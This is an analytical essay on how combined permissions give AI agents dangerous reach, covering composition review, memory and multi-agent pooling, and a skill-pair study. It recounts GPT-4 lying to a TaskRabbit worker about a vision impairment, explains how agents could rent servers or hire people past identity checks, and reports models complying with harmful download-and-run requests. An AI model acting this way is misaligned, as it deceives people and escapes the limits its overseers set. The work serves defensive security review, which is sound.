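One could argue that a gate should not try to limit what an agent could do with its combined permissions. Firms give employees a browser, a mailbox, a computer and a company card without working out everything they could do with them. On this view, the gate should follow the principle of least privilege and check only whether the task needs each permission, leaving harmful uses to supervision and run-time checks. The office assistant would pass, because its duties use all four permissions.

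But an employee can be held responsible for misuse afterwards, while a line of text on a web page may redirect an agent. Run-time checks may also pass every step of renting a server, because each step looks ordinary. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents for a similar reason, and proposes analysing combinations as well. The objection shows that a gate need not refuse everything it finds. A firm might accept the risk that its assistant could rent a server, perhaps with a person approving each payment, but it can only make that choice if it knows about the risk.

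Under rules 1 and 2, each of the four permissions is equally necessary, which counts against the objection that one permission is usually to blame for a joint harm. Blaming the wallet because the assistant cannot pay for a server without it would be arbitrary, and the wallet no longer matters once the hosting company offers a free tier. Giving any general-purpose permission a high rating would still catch many of the worst combinations, and it is good advice for a shell with unrestricted internet access.

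Some joint harms involve no general-purpose permission, as when an agent reads a customer database and emails the data to a stranger. Parisel describes another, in which an agent cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, a 2026 taxonomy, also treats chained tool calls as a recurring class of risk in which no single call is unsafe, but it doesn't count cases. The argument holds as long as some joint harms exist, but how much effort a firm should devote to them depends on how often they occur.

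The hardest objection is that a careful reviewer who sees only a request for a mailbox can still imagine the other permissions an agent might hold, realise that an email address helps to open accounts, and refuse. Such refusals do limit what agents can do. But to block every permission that could contribute to a rented server, the reviewer must refuse all four to every agent, including one that wants only a mailbox.

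The reviewer could instead refuse only the wallet, to every agent. An isolated reviewer who applies a consistent standard gives the same answer about a permission whichever agent asks for it, so the answers form one approved list for the whole firm, and an agent can receive anything on it. If the list contains every permission in a minimal dangerous set of two or more, the reviewer will approve an agent that holds the whole set. If the list omits one of them, the reviewer will refuse an agent that wanted only that permission and would have been safe.

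The conclusion is therefore too strong. Reviewing permissions one at a time can limit an agent's reach if the approved list leaves out at least one permission from every dangerous combination, but someone has to examine combinations to draw up that list. The list also rules out some harmless agents. A ban on wallets matters little to a firm whose agents never buy anything, but it would block a purchasing agent that needs only web access and a wallet, which are safe together.

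### What single review does well

Reviewing permissions one at a time is enough to catch one that is dangerous on its own. For example, the office assistant might also ask for the login to an outside server that a former contractor set up. It could run a program there without using any of its other permissions, so the reviewer can refuse the login without considering the rest of the list.

Removing permissions one at a time is also safe. Spera proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so a reviewer can remove permissions in any order without recomputing the closure. Narrowing a permission is safe too if the narrower version allows nothing new. Microsoft recommends narrowing each permission by resource, data type and operation, such as reading or exporting. Although these cuts limit what the agent can do, they may lead it to use its remaining permissions differently. An assistant that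 loses its calendar tool might write a program to do the same job, which it could already do but which the firm watches less closely.

People may also judge small requests better than long lists. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that fatigue and rubber-stamping become a systemic risk if humans must approve large numbers of agent actions they did not initiate. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. These are reasons to keep decisions both small and few, but asking about every permission separately increases the number of decisions. A program that computes the closure can give the reviewer one decision about the whole set and show the chain of steps that makes it dangerous.

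Threat modelling means working out systematically how a system could fail or be attacked. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends starting with individual components because they are easier to model than a broad system. It suggests beginning with credentials, the environment the agent runs in, the points that enforce policy, and the tools. For a credential, a team would ask which services an attacker could reach by stealing it.

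The same guide says that tests of combinations should be "first-class security tests". The two recommendations are compatible, because a reviewer has to understand the parts before writing composition rules. For example, writing rule 1 requires noticing that a mailbox receives confirmation links. OpenAI also advises recording the expected effect of each capability. Such a record could start a rule list if it included what each capability helps an agent obtain.

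### When separate assessments add up

Separate assessments can be enough if there is a reliable way to add them up. One example is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. NIST, the US standards agency, says the Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed it. Each release has a privacy loss, ε. Changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.11 when ε is 0.1.

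Steinke (2022), in *Composition Basics*, explains how these losses combine. If the noise in each release is independent, the probability of a whole series of results is the product of their separate probabilities. The factors therefore multiply and the losses add:

(e^0.1)¹⁰ = e^1.0

Ten releases, each with a privacy loss of 0.1, have a total loss of at most 1.0. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to a monetary budget that a designer divides among the parts of a system. An agency with a total budget of 1.0 can decide on the next release by checking how much remains, without studying how it might interact with earlier ones. The actual loss may be less than the sum but never more. For 1,000 releases at 0.1 each, the sum is 100, but a more advanced theorem Steinke presents gives about 22, with an allowance of one in a million for rare results.

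An earlier privacy technique, k-anonymity, has no such budget. It makes details such as age and postcode less precise until each record matches at least k − 1 others on those details. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which two hospitals publish patient records in this form. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in the first hospital's table and six in the second's could be hers. Only one disease, AIDS, appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis. Each table meets its hospital's standard, and neither would reveal her diagnosis on its own.

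The 2025 paper *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* concludes that k-anonymity is unsuitable for repeated releases of data about the same people, because combining two overlapping datasets can leave a record with no protection. It contrasts this with a guarantee that weakens gradually. The safety of a set of permissions can disappear just as abruptly as k-anonymity's protection, as it does when the office assistant gains its fourth permission.

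A firm could still give each permission a number of points and limit the total, but whether this works depends on how the points are assigned. Iyer and Suresh Babu's system adds up ratings when it chooses between routes to a goal, with 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. If a firm used that scale to limit grants, an agent could hold any number of low-risk tools, whatever they could do together. Other scales can work in particular cases. Under rules 1 and 2, giving each of the office assistant's permissions one point and setting the limit at three gives the right answer for every subset, but only because whoever chose the points already knew about the combination.

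If a firm assigns points to each permission and limits an agent's total, and several combinations are dangerous, there may be no set of points that blocks all of them and allows every harmless one. Suppose a finance agent could receive four permissions, and only two pairs of them are dangerous. If it can read customer records and send external email, it can leak the records. If it can change suppliers' bank details and release payments, it can pay a fraudster. Each dangerous pair must exceed the limit, so the four permissions together must total more than twice the limit. But the four also divide into two harmless pairs, records with bank details and email with payments. Each of those must stay within the limit, so the four together can total at most twice the limit. No points satisfy both requirements. The firm can set the limit low enough to block both dangerous pairs, but it will then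 refuse at least one harmless pair.

### Isolated and incremental review

Incremental review means assessing a new permission together with all those the agent already holds. It suits the many agents that gain permissions gradually. OpenAI's developer guide recommends adding tools to a single agent gradually, and its enterprise guide recommends reassessing an agent when it gains new tools or data access.

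Incremental review can be exact, relative to the reviewer's rules, if the reviewer computes the closure of the whole resulting set at each step and refuses any permission that would make the set dangerous. The agent then never holds a dangerous set. Every subset of a safe set is also safe, so the reviewer will approve every permission on a safe list, whatever order the requests arrive in. A reviewer who only checked the new permission against each earlier one separately could allow a dangerous set, and would approve all four of the office assistant's permissions.

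If the full list of permissions is dangerous, the ones the agent gets depend on the order in which the reviewer considers them. For the office assistant, the reviewer always approves the first three permissions, whichever ones they are, and always refuses the fourth.

| Last request, which the reviewer refuses | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Wallet | Buy small items |
| Code execution | Tidy spreadsheets by running programs |
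| Mailbox | Arrange appointments by email |
| Web access | Compare suppliers online or buy from their websites |

All four results are equally safe under rules 1 and 2, but not equally useful. The firm would probably prefer to give up the wallet, since the assistant only buys things occasionally. But the assistant will lose web access instead if someone happens to request that permission last.

The order of requests can also change how many permissions the reviewer refuses. Suppose a firm forbids sending customer data outside the firm, which an agent could do with access to the customer database and either a mailbox or the web. If the agent gets database access first, the reviewer must refuse both mailbox and web access. If the agent asks for database access last, the reviewer must refuse only that request.

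Adding up the risk from each permission does not remove this problem. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021) describes PrivateKube, a system that divides a privacy budget among programs that process the same data. It guarantees a fair share to the first programs that request one, up to a fixed number, and later programs compete for what is left.

A reviewer can avoid an arbitrary result by reconsidering the whole list after refusing a permission. For the office assistant, this means choosing among the four safe sets of three permissions. In general, the reviewer tries to leave out at least one permission from every minimal dangerous set while losing as little usefulness as possible. This is a version of the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard but manageable for a short list of permissions.

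Swapping one permission for another is less reliable once the agent has started work. Suppose the office assistant has web access, a mailbox and code execution, and has already opened a hosting account. The firm then withdraws the mailbox and grants the wallet. The three current permissions are safe together, but the assistant still has the hosting account, and under rule 2 that account, the wallet and code execution together let it run a program on an outside machine. OpenAI's enterprise guide advises firms to review "any durable effects" when temporary authority expires. An incremental reviewer therefore has to count the accounts an agent has acquired as well as the permissions it was given.

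## How an agent's reach grows after the grant

An agent's reach can grow after a reviewer approves its permissions, even if no one at the firm makes an obvious mistake. One approved permission may let the agent do what the reviewer meant to prevent by refusing another. Later approvals add more permissions, and the agent may keep what it gained in earlier work or share it with other agents.

### Permissions that do the work of others

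Refusing an agent a narrow permission achieves little if it holds a general-purpose one that allows the same actions. For each general-purpose permission, a reviewer can ask which narrower permissions it can replace and what limit would prevent that.

An agent that can run code can write the tools it lacks, but not things that somebody else has to provide. For example, it can generate the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, but the wallet will be empty until somebody sends it funds. The most useful limit is to give the container where the code runs no network connection, or one that reaches only a few named addresses. The firm should also keep passwords and access keys out of the container, because any program the agent writes there could read them.

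An agent with separate web access can still get programs and their output out of a container that has no network connection. The harness returns each program's output to the model as text, and the model can paste that text into a web form. The office assistant could therefore write its program in the container and upload it to a rented server through the browser.

Many online services email confirmation links for new accounts and reset links for forgotten passwords, so whoever can read a mailbox can open new accounts and also take over old ones registered to that address. The office assistant's mailbox is new, so the assistant can use it to recover only accounts it opened itself. If the firm had instead let the assistant read the office manager's mail, the assistant could reset the manager's password at every such service, unless the service also required a second proof, such as a code sent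 to a phone.

The firm could prevent this by setting the mailbox to accept mail only from suppliers it has named, so that confirmation and reset links from other companies never arrive. The assistant could still arrange appointments with those suppliers, but it could not deal with a new supplier until somebody added it to the list.

An agent that can spend money can get the effect of a permission it lacks whenever somebody will sell it. A spending cap limits how much the agent can buy, and a list of approved merchants limits what it can buy. But the list gives little protection once it includes a general marketplace, because the agent can then order anything sold there. An interpreter weakens a list of approved tools in the same way.

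### GPT-4 and the hired worker

An early test of a model with money to spend took place in 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, access to several versions of the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this agent, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at these tasks.

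In *The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals describes a well-known episode from the tests, which it ran. The model had to get past CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, but the version under test could not process images. In the prompt, ARC told the model to use 2Captcha, a service that solves such puzzles for a fee, and to hire a person to open the account, because signing up required solving a CAPTCHA. ARC also supplied an account at TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, along with a false name, a phone number, a mailbox and a debit card holding 250 dollars. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out the model's commands by hand and typed back what each page showed.

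The model offered 20 dollars for the job, and a worker opened the account within minutes. When the model tried to log in, it got another CAPTCHA and decided to give the puzzle to a copy of itself, which could not have seen it either. The researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot and received the answer, but a second puzzle appeared. The worker asked, with a laugh, whether the model was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle, but the CAPTCHA timed out before the model had left a five-star review and a tip and gone back to submit the answer. The researcher then ended the run.

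OpenAI's shorter account omits the hint and the timeout and ends when the worker supplies the results. Since the idea of hiring someone also came from the prompt, the episode is weak evidence of what GPT-4 would have done on its own, though it is better evidence of what the permissions allowed. The model had no tool for reading images, but it used a marketplace account and a card to get a person to read them for a displayed total of $28.64, which is within the office assistant's budget. A working 2Captcha account would also have let the model pay to have more puzzles solved without hiring anyone again.

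The same team, by then renamed METR, later studied resource acquisition and self-copying more systematically. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) call the combination "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. ARC Evals notes that in this work humans no longer helped agents that were stuck and intervened only to get past a model's refusals.

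Another test in the system card shows how uncertain the last step of a chain can be. An outside tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching scientific papers, looking up molecules, planning chemical syntheses and checking whether a compound was for sale. By chaining these tools together with GPT-4, the tester started from a harmless leukaemia drug and found alternative compounds that a supplier would sell. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not establish whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or made a mistake. A reviewer who had left this purchase out of the composition rules, trusting the supplier to check addresses, would have been wrong in this case.

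### What agents can now buy, and whom they can hire

In 2023 the researchers had to give the model an ordinary debit card and a false name. Payment companies now build products for agents. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced wallets that let agents spend, earn and trade, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. In June Mastercard (2026) launched a service for payments between software agents, with more than 30 partners. The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent* describes an agent that has its own bank account number and debit card and can pay people as well as companies. It is so far available by invitation only.

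Many of these payments are too small and frequent for a person to approve each one. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research Visa funded, reports that agents already buy data and computing time. One payment protocol, x402, handled about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, excluding test activity. That is about 14 cents a payment, although the article calls the average a fraction of a cent. At 14 cents each, the office assistant's wallet would cover more than 350 purchases.

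Such payments can also remove the need for an account. In August 2026 the internet company Cloudflare announced wallets that will let agents try out online services for small fees. The agents will not have to create accounts or wait for someone to approve each transaction, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls* (2026). If a hosting company sold server time this way, the office assistant could use its web access, wallet and code execution to rent a server. The firm could no longer prevent this by withholding the mailbox.

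Agents can also hire people directly. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software post tasks, choose workers and pay them. By its own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up when JURIST published *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions experiments including an AI-managed laundromat.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 of them (32.7%) through software connections instead of the website. A person can use the same connections, so this does not prove that AI agents chose to post those tasks. Some evidence suggests that agents were involved, however. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently working from inside a code editor, posted seven software and design tasks,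 and the most active account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. The site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task submitted through a software connection, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether an agent had posted a task.

The median price was 25 dollars per worker, so the office assistant would have enough in its wallet to hire two. Some of the tasks would get an agent past checks that might otherwise stop it. One poster offered 12 to 15 dollars for a new Gmail account registered with Google Voice, which provides a phone number. Others offered three to five dollars in cryptocurrency for registering with financial platforms and completing their identity checks. A hosting company that requires a phone number or an identity document would probably stop the office assistant if it acted alone, but perhaps not if it hired someone first. These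 prices were advertised in the first two weeks of a new site, and the advertisements don't show that anyone did the work.

An agent that hires people gains only what they agree to do, so *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes too far in arguing that it gains all the physical capabilities a human has. But workers can judge a task only by what they are told. In a hypothetical example from JURIST, an agent has to find out a person's daily routine. It pays one worker to note when someone leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside a house. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and whoever instructed it see the results together.

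Consumers have been slower to let agents spend. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet* reports that DoorDash and Uber have received relatively few orders from agents, and that major retailers have blocked agents from their sites. OpenAI's wallet currently requires the user to approve each purchase, but OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance within limits.

Payment limits can cover much more than the amount spent. Wirex lets customers restrict merchants, countries and daily spending, and the agent cannot change these rules. In *Why agentic commerce needs wallets built for policy and auditability* (Sava, 2026), Melvin Philips, an engineer at Lead Bank, adds limits on the rate, timing and category of payments. He warns that without such limits, a chain of tools can widen the set of vendors an agent pays without anyone noticing until the accounts are reconciled. Restricting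 the office assistant to a few stationery shops would limit its reach more than reducing its balance from 50 dollars to 30.

### How permissions accumulate

Permission creep is the gradual build-up of access that an agent no longer needs or that nobody has reviewed as a whole. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, told IT Brew in *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up permissions to solve a specific problem and then forget to close them. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent an administrator role to get a trial running and never narrow it. It adds that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

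Employees accumulate access too, but Michael Scott, head of security at Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that the problem is different for agents. One agent may work for several employees with different permissions, and it may create another agent to handle part of a task. Immuta sells software for controlling access to data, so it benefits if customers share his concern. Still, an agent that borrows the permissions of whoever is using it is harder to review, because it has no single list of permissions. The reviewer has to compute a closure for each user, and one for all the users together if the agent can carry information between them.

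Agustin Huerta, a senior vice-president at the technology company Globant, told IT Brew that few organisations give agents much freedom to act and most let them retrieve records and draft text. Such an agent may become dangerous if someone later lets it send the drafts.

A higher spending limit can matter as much as a new permission. Cloudflare's planned wallets will let an agent that reaches its limit ask for more money. Whoever approves the request may see only an amount. One RentAHuman poster offered 150 dollars for each verified account on a financial platform, so raising a wallet's balance from 50 to 200 dollars could let an agent make the same offer.

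An agent's accumulated permissions are harder to see when different people approve them. Suppose the firm's IT department approves the office assistant's mailbox and container, finance approves its wallet, and the office manager approves web access. Each applies a sensible standard to the requests it receives, and the assistant ends up with all four permissions.

The firm needs one register of what each agent holds, and every department has to use it to check the resulting set of permissions before approving a request. If only finance checks and its request comes first, it will see that the agent would hold only a wallet, and approve it. The last department to decide then completes the dangerous set without checking what the agent already holds. Immuta partly addresses this problem by requiring a review before anyone publishes an agent or connects it to a new service.

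The number of combinations grows faster than the list. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, one with each permission the agent already has. To illustrate how small risks can add up, suppose each pair independently had a 1% chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one of the 45 pairs was dangerous would be:

1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36%

With eleven permissions and 55 pairs it would be about 42%, and with twenty permissions and 190 pairs about 85%.

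The 1% is invented, and real pairs are not independent, because a single general-purpose permission can make many pairs dangerous at once. The chance of at least one dangerous pair would be 1% if all 45 pairs were always dangerous or safe together, and 45% if no two could be dangerous at the same time. The calculation also ignores larger combinations. Ten permissions form 120 triples, and under rules 1 and 2 the office assistant has no dangerous pair or triple. A reviewer who has composition rules should compute the closure instead of estimating a probability, but the illustration does show why a reviewer who has checked an agent with ten permissions knows little about the same agent with twenty.

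### What an agent carries from one session to the next

A session is a single run of an agent, from receiving a task to finishing it. Many agents have a memory, often just a file of notes, that the harness gives the model in later sessions. If a firm grants different permissions for different sessions, memory can combine permissions that the reviewer assessed separately.

Suppose the office assistant has web access and a mailbox on Monday, and web access, code execution and the wallet on Tuesday. Each set is safe under rules 1 and 2. But on Monday the assistant can open a hosting account and write the password in its notes. On Tuesday it can read the notes, log in, pay for a server and upload a program. The reviewer should therefore have computed the closure of Tuesday's permissions plus everything the assistant could have kept from Monday.

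Spera's closures never remove a capability once it is added. This can overstate the reach of an agent that forgets everything between sessions, but it is about right for one with a memory.

Deleting the notes might not help, because an agent can store information elsewhere. The hosting company's confirmation message stays in the mailbox, and if the assistant has access to the mailbox again on Wednesday, it can request a new password. Files in the container, drafts on a website and entries in a shared calendar can also carry information between sessions. To separate two sessions, the firm has to clear or withhold every place the agent can write to in the first and read in the second, and close any accounts it has opened.

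Memory can also carry an attack from one session to the next. On Monday the assistant might read a web page containing a prompt injection and copy the instructions into its notes as though they were part of its task. On Tuesday those instructions would reach an agent that could spend money, even if it visited no untrusted pages that day. A firm that separates reading the web from making payments would lose much of the benefit if both sessions shared one set of notes.

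Spending limits can have the same gap. Coinbase's wallets let users cap what an agent spends in each session. If a merchant accepts prepaid credit, an agent with a $20 cap could build up $100 of credit over five sessions, then make a purchase that the cap seemed to rule out. A limit on total spending would prevent this.

### Agents that pool what they hold

Two agents working at the same time can combine their permissions much as one agent can across two sessions. Spera's criterion in effect treats a group of agents as one agent that holds all their permissions. If each agent is safe on its own, the group is unsafe exactly when their combined permissions contain a minimal dangerous set.

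Agents that work together can combine their permissions in ways that nobody may have reviewed. Two agents with ten permissions each have 45 pairs apiece, or 90 in total. If no permission appears on both lists, together they have 20 permissions and 190 pairs. Each of the 100 extra pairs contains one permission from each agent, so neither agent's reviewer would have considered it.

The criterion assumes that each agent can use whatever the others hold. If the office assistant's permissions were split between two assistants, a way to exchange text, such as a shared folder or ticketing system, would be enough. Suppose one assistant has web access and the mailbox, while the other has code execution and the wallet. The second writes a program and sends it to the first, which opens a hosting account and uploads the program when the server is ready. If the wallet reveals a card number, the second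 assistant can send that too. If the wallet hides the number, as OpenAI's does, the second assistant can still make the payment when the first asks.

A firm can prevent agents from pooling their permissions by closing the channels between them, or by making an agent refuse certain requests from other agents. Closing channels can be difficult when the agents need to work together, which is often why the firm has several. Refusal is more reliable when it is enforced outside the model, for example by a wallet that rejects payments to hosting companies, than when it depends on the model's judgement.

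Delegation is easier to control. Scott recommends that an agent delegating a task pass on only the permissions the task requires. If every subordinate agent receives only permissions that its parent holds, the group's combined list is the same as the parent's, however many subordinates there are. Under Spera's criterion, the reviewer then needs to check only the parent. This no longer holds if a subordinate has permissions of its own, as an outside company's agent usually does.

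The reviewer also has to decide which agents count as a group. Any agent with a mailbox can write to any other agent with one, and a group of all such agents in the world would almost certainly be unsafe. Grouping them this way runs into Miller's problem of assuming that every outsider will cooperate. One practical approach is to pool the permissions of the firm's own agents that can exchange messages, and to use composition rules to describe what outside agents, companies and hired workers will do for someone who asks or pays.

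### When to review again

An approval should state the assumptions behind it, so the firm can tell when one stops being true. The office assistant's approval might depend on a particular merchant list, on hosting companies requiring an email address, and on no other agent having access to its calendar. The following changes should prompt a new review.

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| The agent receives a new permission, a wider scope or a higher spending limit | The closure of the whole resulting list |
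| The agent opens an account or obtains a password or key | The closure with the new account or credential added |
| An outside company changes what it sells or how it checks customers | The composition rules, then every agent they affect |
| The agent gains a memory, or a way to exchange messages with another agent | The closure of everything that the sessions or agents hold between them |
| The agent begins to read material that a new group of outsiders can write | Whether the firm still accepts the harmful outcomes it previously thought unlikely |
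| The firm changes the model or the harness | Any step the reviewer ruled out because the agent could not carry it out |

The first two rows describe events inside the firm, and software could detect most of them. Changes outside the firm are harder to notice. For example, a hosting company that adds a free tier won't warn its customers' security teams that the change has made their agents more dangerous. Somebody has to maintain the composition rules and check regularly for such changes.

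Switching an agent to a better model can make earlier safety judgements outdated, because the new model may complete a longer chain of steps. A closure assumes that the agent will make every combination the rules allow, so a verdict of "safe" depends on the model's limits only if the rules do. But reviewers rely on such limits when they leave out rules that they believe no agent could follow, and firms sometimes rely on them when they accept a dangerous set of permissions because they expect the agent to fail.

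OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is an early example. ARC did not test the released version, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI considered both improvements relevant to the limits ARC had found. During the TaskRabbit run, for instance, the harness had warned the model that it was about to run out of room for text. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test and fine-tune the final version before anyone could reliably judge the risk. A firm that had approved an agent because of ARC's result would have been relying on a test of a weaker model than the one it was using.

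Some changes will escape notice, so approvals should also expire. Microsoft recommends regular access reviews, time-limited access and mandatory re-approval when an agent's work changes materially. Mauriello wants banks and other providers to end permissions automatically, because he doesn't expect users to remember to withdraw them. However, an agent may stop in the middle of useful work when its approval expires, and renewal requests add to approval fatigue. A firm can reduce that burden by having a program recompute the closure whenever the register or the rules change, and asking a person to decide only when an agent can reach something new.

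## How often combinations turn into harmful action

A firm that has a program recompute closures will want to know how often it will find a dangerous combination, and how many of those findings will deserve a person's time. The answer depends on three different rates:

- The match rate is the share of combinations that match a pattern somebody has listed as dangerous.
- The confirmation rate is the share of those matches that a person, after looking at the details, judges to be a real risk.
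- The action rate is how often an agent that holds such a combination uses it to do harm.

A crude list of patterns can produce a high match rate, and models might never act on a confirmed risk. Any one of the three rates is therefore weak evidence of the other two.

### Pairs of skills that match a pattern

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure all three rates for skills. They attempted to download all 5,128 skills listed on ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520. They logged 286 of the failures, but 269 of those skills turned out to be available, so faults in the download tool probably explain most of the logged failures. Over 3,000 other failures remain unexplained.

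The SkillReact system labels each skill with up to eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment settings, starting programs, using credentials and reading system information. It then compares the labels with ten patterns, each of which works like a composition rule whose result is a type of attack. The "data exfiltration" pattern, for example, combines reading files with sending data out.

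Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched at least one of the ten patterns on their own, and the other 651 matched none. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, of which SkillReact flagged 47,075, a match rate of 22.25%.

This rate depends heavily on the choice of patterns. Data exfiltration appears in 71.6% of the flagged pairs, and without that pattern the match rate would have been 12.5%. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, ran a different checker on the security policies for a catalogue of 32 tools. With the same tools in both modes, it blocked 79.2% of policy pairs in its default mode and 42.5% in a more permissive one.

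The labels are also noisy. SkillReact assigns them by searching a skill's code and description for set phrases, so a skill with "no API keys needed" in its description can get the credentials label. Wang and colleagues compared SkillReact's labels for 50 skills with those of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement averaged 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.50 for sending data out, the label that affects the match rate most, and 0.03 for reading files, which affects it second most. The model may also have made mistakes, but the match rate relies so much on the file-reading label that it needs checking by hand.

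SkillReact's patterns also cannot reveal a danger that needs three or more skills. Three of the ten patterns list three capabilities, but each of those contains a two-capability pattern. Any group of skills that matches a pattern therefore includes a single skill or a pair that matches one. The office assistant has no dangerous pair or triple under rules 1 and 2, so a study designed this way would not count cases like it. The match rate probably overstates the danger from pairs, and it leaves out larger combinations that are dangerous only as a whole.

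### What an auditor confirmed

To estimate the confirmation rate, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 matches, 20 for each pattern. A match is one pair together with one pattern, and some pairs match several patterns, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. Two language models judged each sampled match, and a human auditor then reviewed all 200. The auditor could reject a match because a skill lacked the capability on its label, or because both capabilities were real but no plausible use of them would lead to the harm.

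The auditor confirmed 39 of the 200. Wang and colleagues weighted each pattern by how common it is and estimated a confirmation rate of 18.2%, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

| Pattern | Confirmed, out of 20 | Share of all matches |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 2 | 42.7% |
| Environment exfiltration (settings sent out) | 5 | 22.6% |
| Credential theft | 5 | 17.2% |
| Privilege escalation | 9 | 1.5% |
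| Reverse shell (remote control from outside) | 1 | 0.07% |

Data exfiltration, the most common pattern, was one of the least reliable. It makes up so much of the total that one more or one fewer confirmed case among its 20 would have changed the overall rate by about two percentage points.

The human audit was not fully independent, because one person did all of it and saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The models gave the same verdict on 159 matches, and the auditor upheld all of those verdicts. The models may have been right each time, or the auditor may have tended to defer to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a second auditor who decides before seeing the models' verdicts.

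A reviewer who installs skills would rather know the share of risky pairs than the share of correct matches. Wang and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the match rate by the confirmation rate:

22.25% × 18.2% ≈ 4.05%

At 4.05%, about 8,570 of the 211,575 pairs would be risky. This calculation assumes that a pair's matches are either all real or all false, and that risky pairs have about as many matches as other flagged pairs, roughly 1.7 each. They may well have more. For example, a pair of skills that can read files, use credentials and send data out matches three patterns at once. Extrapolating from the sample gives about 14,360 real matches, so 2.3% of pairs would be risky if each risky pair had three of those matches, and 6.8% if each had only one. The true figure could therefore be above or below 4.05%, even if the audit was exactly right.

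The estimate still gives a rough idea of the work involved. If someone installs ten of the 651 skills at random, they form 45 pairs. SkillReact would flag about ten of these on average, and about two of those would be real risks. That is about 4% of all the pairs, roughly four times the 1% assumed in the earlier illustration of growing lists. Checking ten pairs to find two is tolerable for a firm that installs skills a few times a year, but probably not for one that does so every day. Real users also don't choose skills at random. Someone who wants an agent to analyse expenses and send out the results will look for one skill that reads files and another that sends data, and that pair matches the most common pattern.

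### Whether a model acts on the combination

Wang and colleagues first gave three of Anthropic's Claude models abstract descriptions of pairs of capabilities. They then requested a harmful action directly, indirectly, or through injected text. The models made a harmful tool call in 17 of 81 trials (21%), but in none of the 27 trials with injected text. Sonnet 4.6 made the most harmful calls, with 10 in 27 trials, compared with four for Haiku 4.5 and three for Opus 4.

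The next trials used the text of real skills. The researchers chose 13 pairs that matched the "dropper" pattern, in which an agent downloads a program, saves it and runs it. Every pair included the same popular note-taking skill. Asked to download, save and run a program, Haiku 4.5 tried to comply in all 39 trials, although in three it stopped after requesting the download. In a repeat with nine trials per model and stricter isolation from other settings, Haiku attempted the whole sequence every time, Opus 4.7 attempted only the download in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

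Sonnet had been the most willing model in the first set of trials, so a model's readiness to do harm in one test is a poor guide to what it will do in another. Six models from other developers varied just as widely when given the same request. Three agreed to all of it in all nine trials, and one did so only once. The six models had no tools, so the researchers counted their written replies.

These results do not establish that the combination of skills caused the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested that separately by sending the same request to the six non-Claude models and changing only the skills available to them.

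| Skills installed | Replies that complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| The note-taking skill only | 12 |
| The other skill only | 11 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 |
| The pair that matches the dropper pattern | 11 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, and it was no higher with the matching pair than with an unrelated pair. Skill text on any topic seems to have made the models somewhat less compliant. With only 18 replies per row, the small differences among the last four rows are not meaningful.

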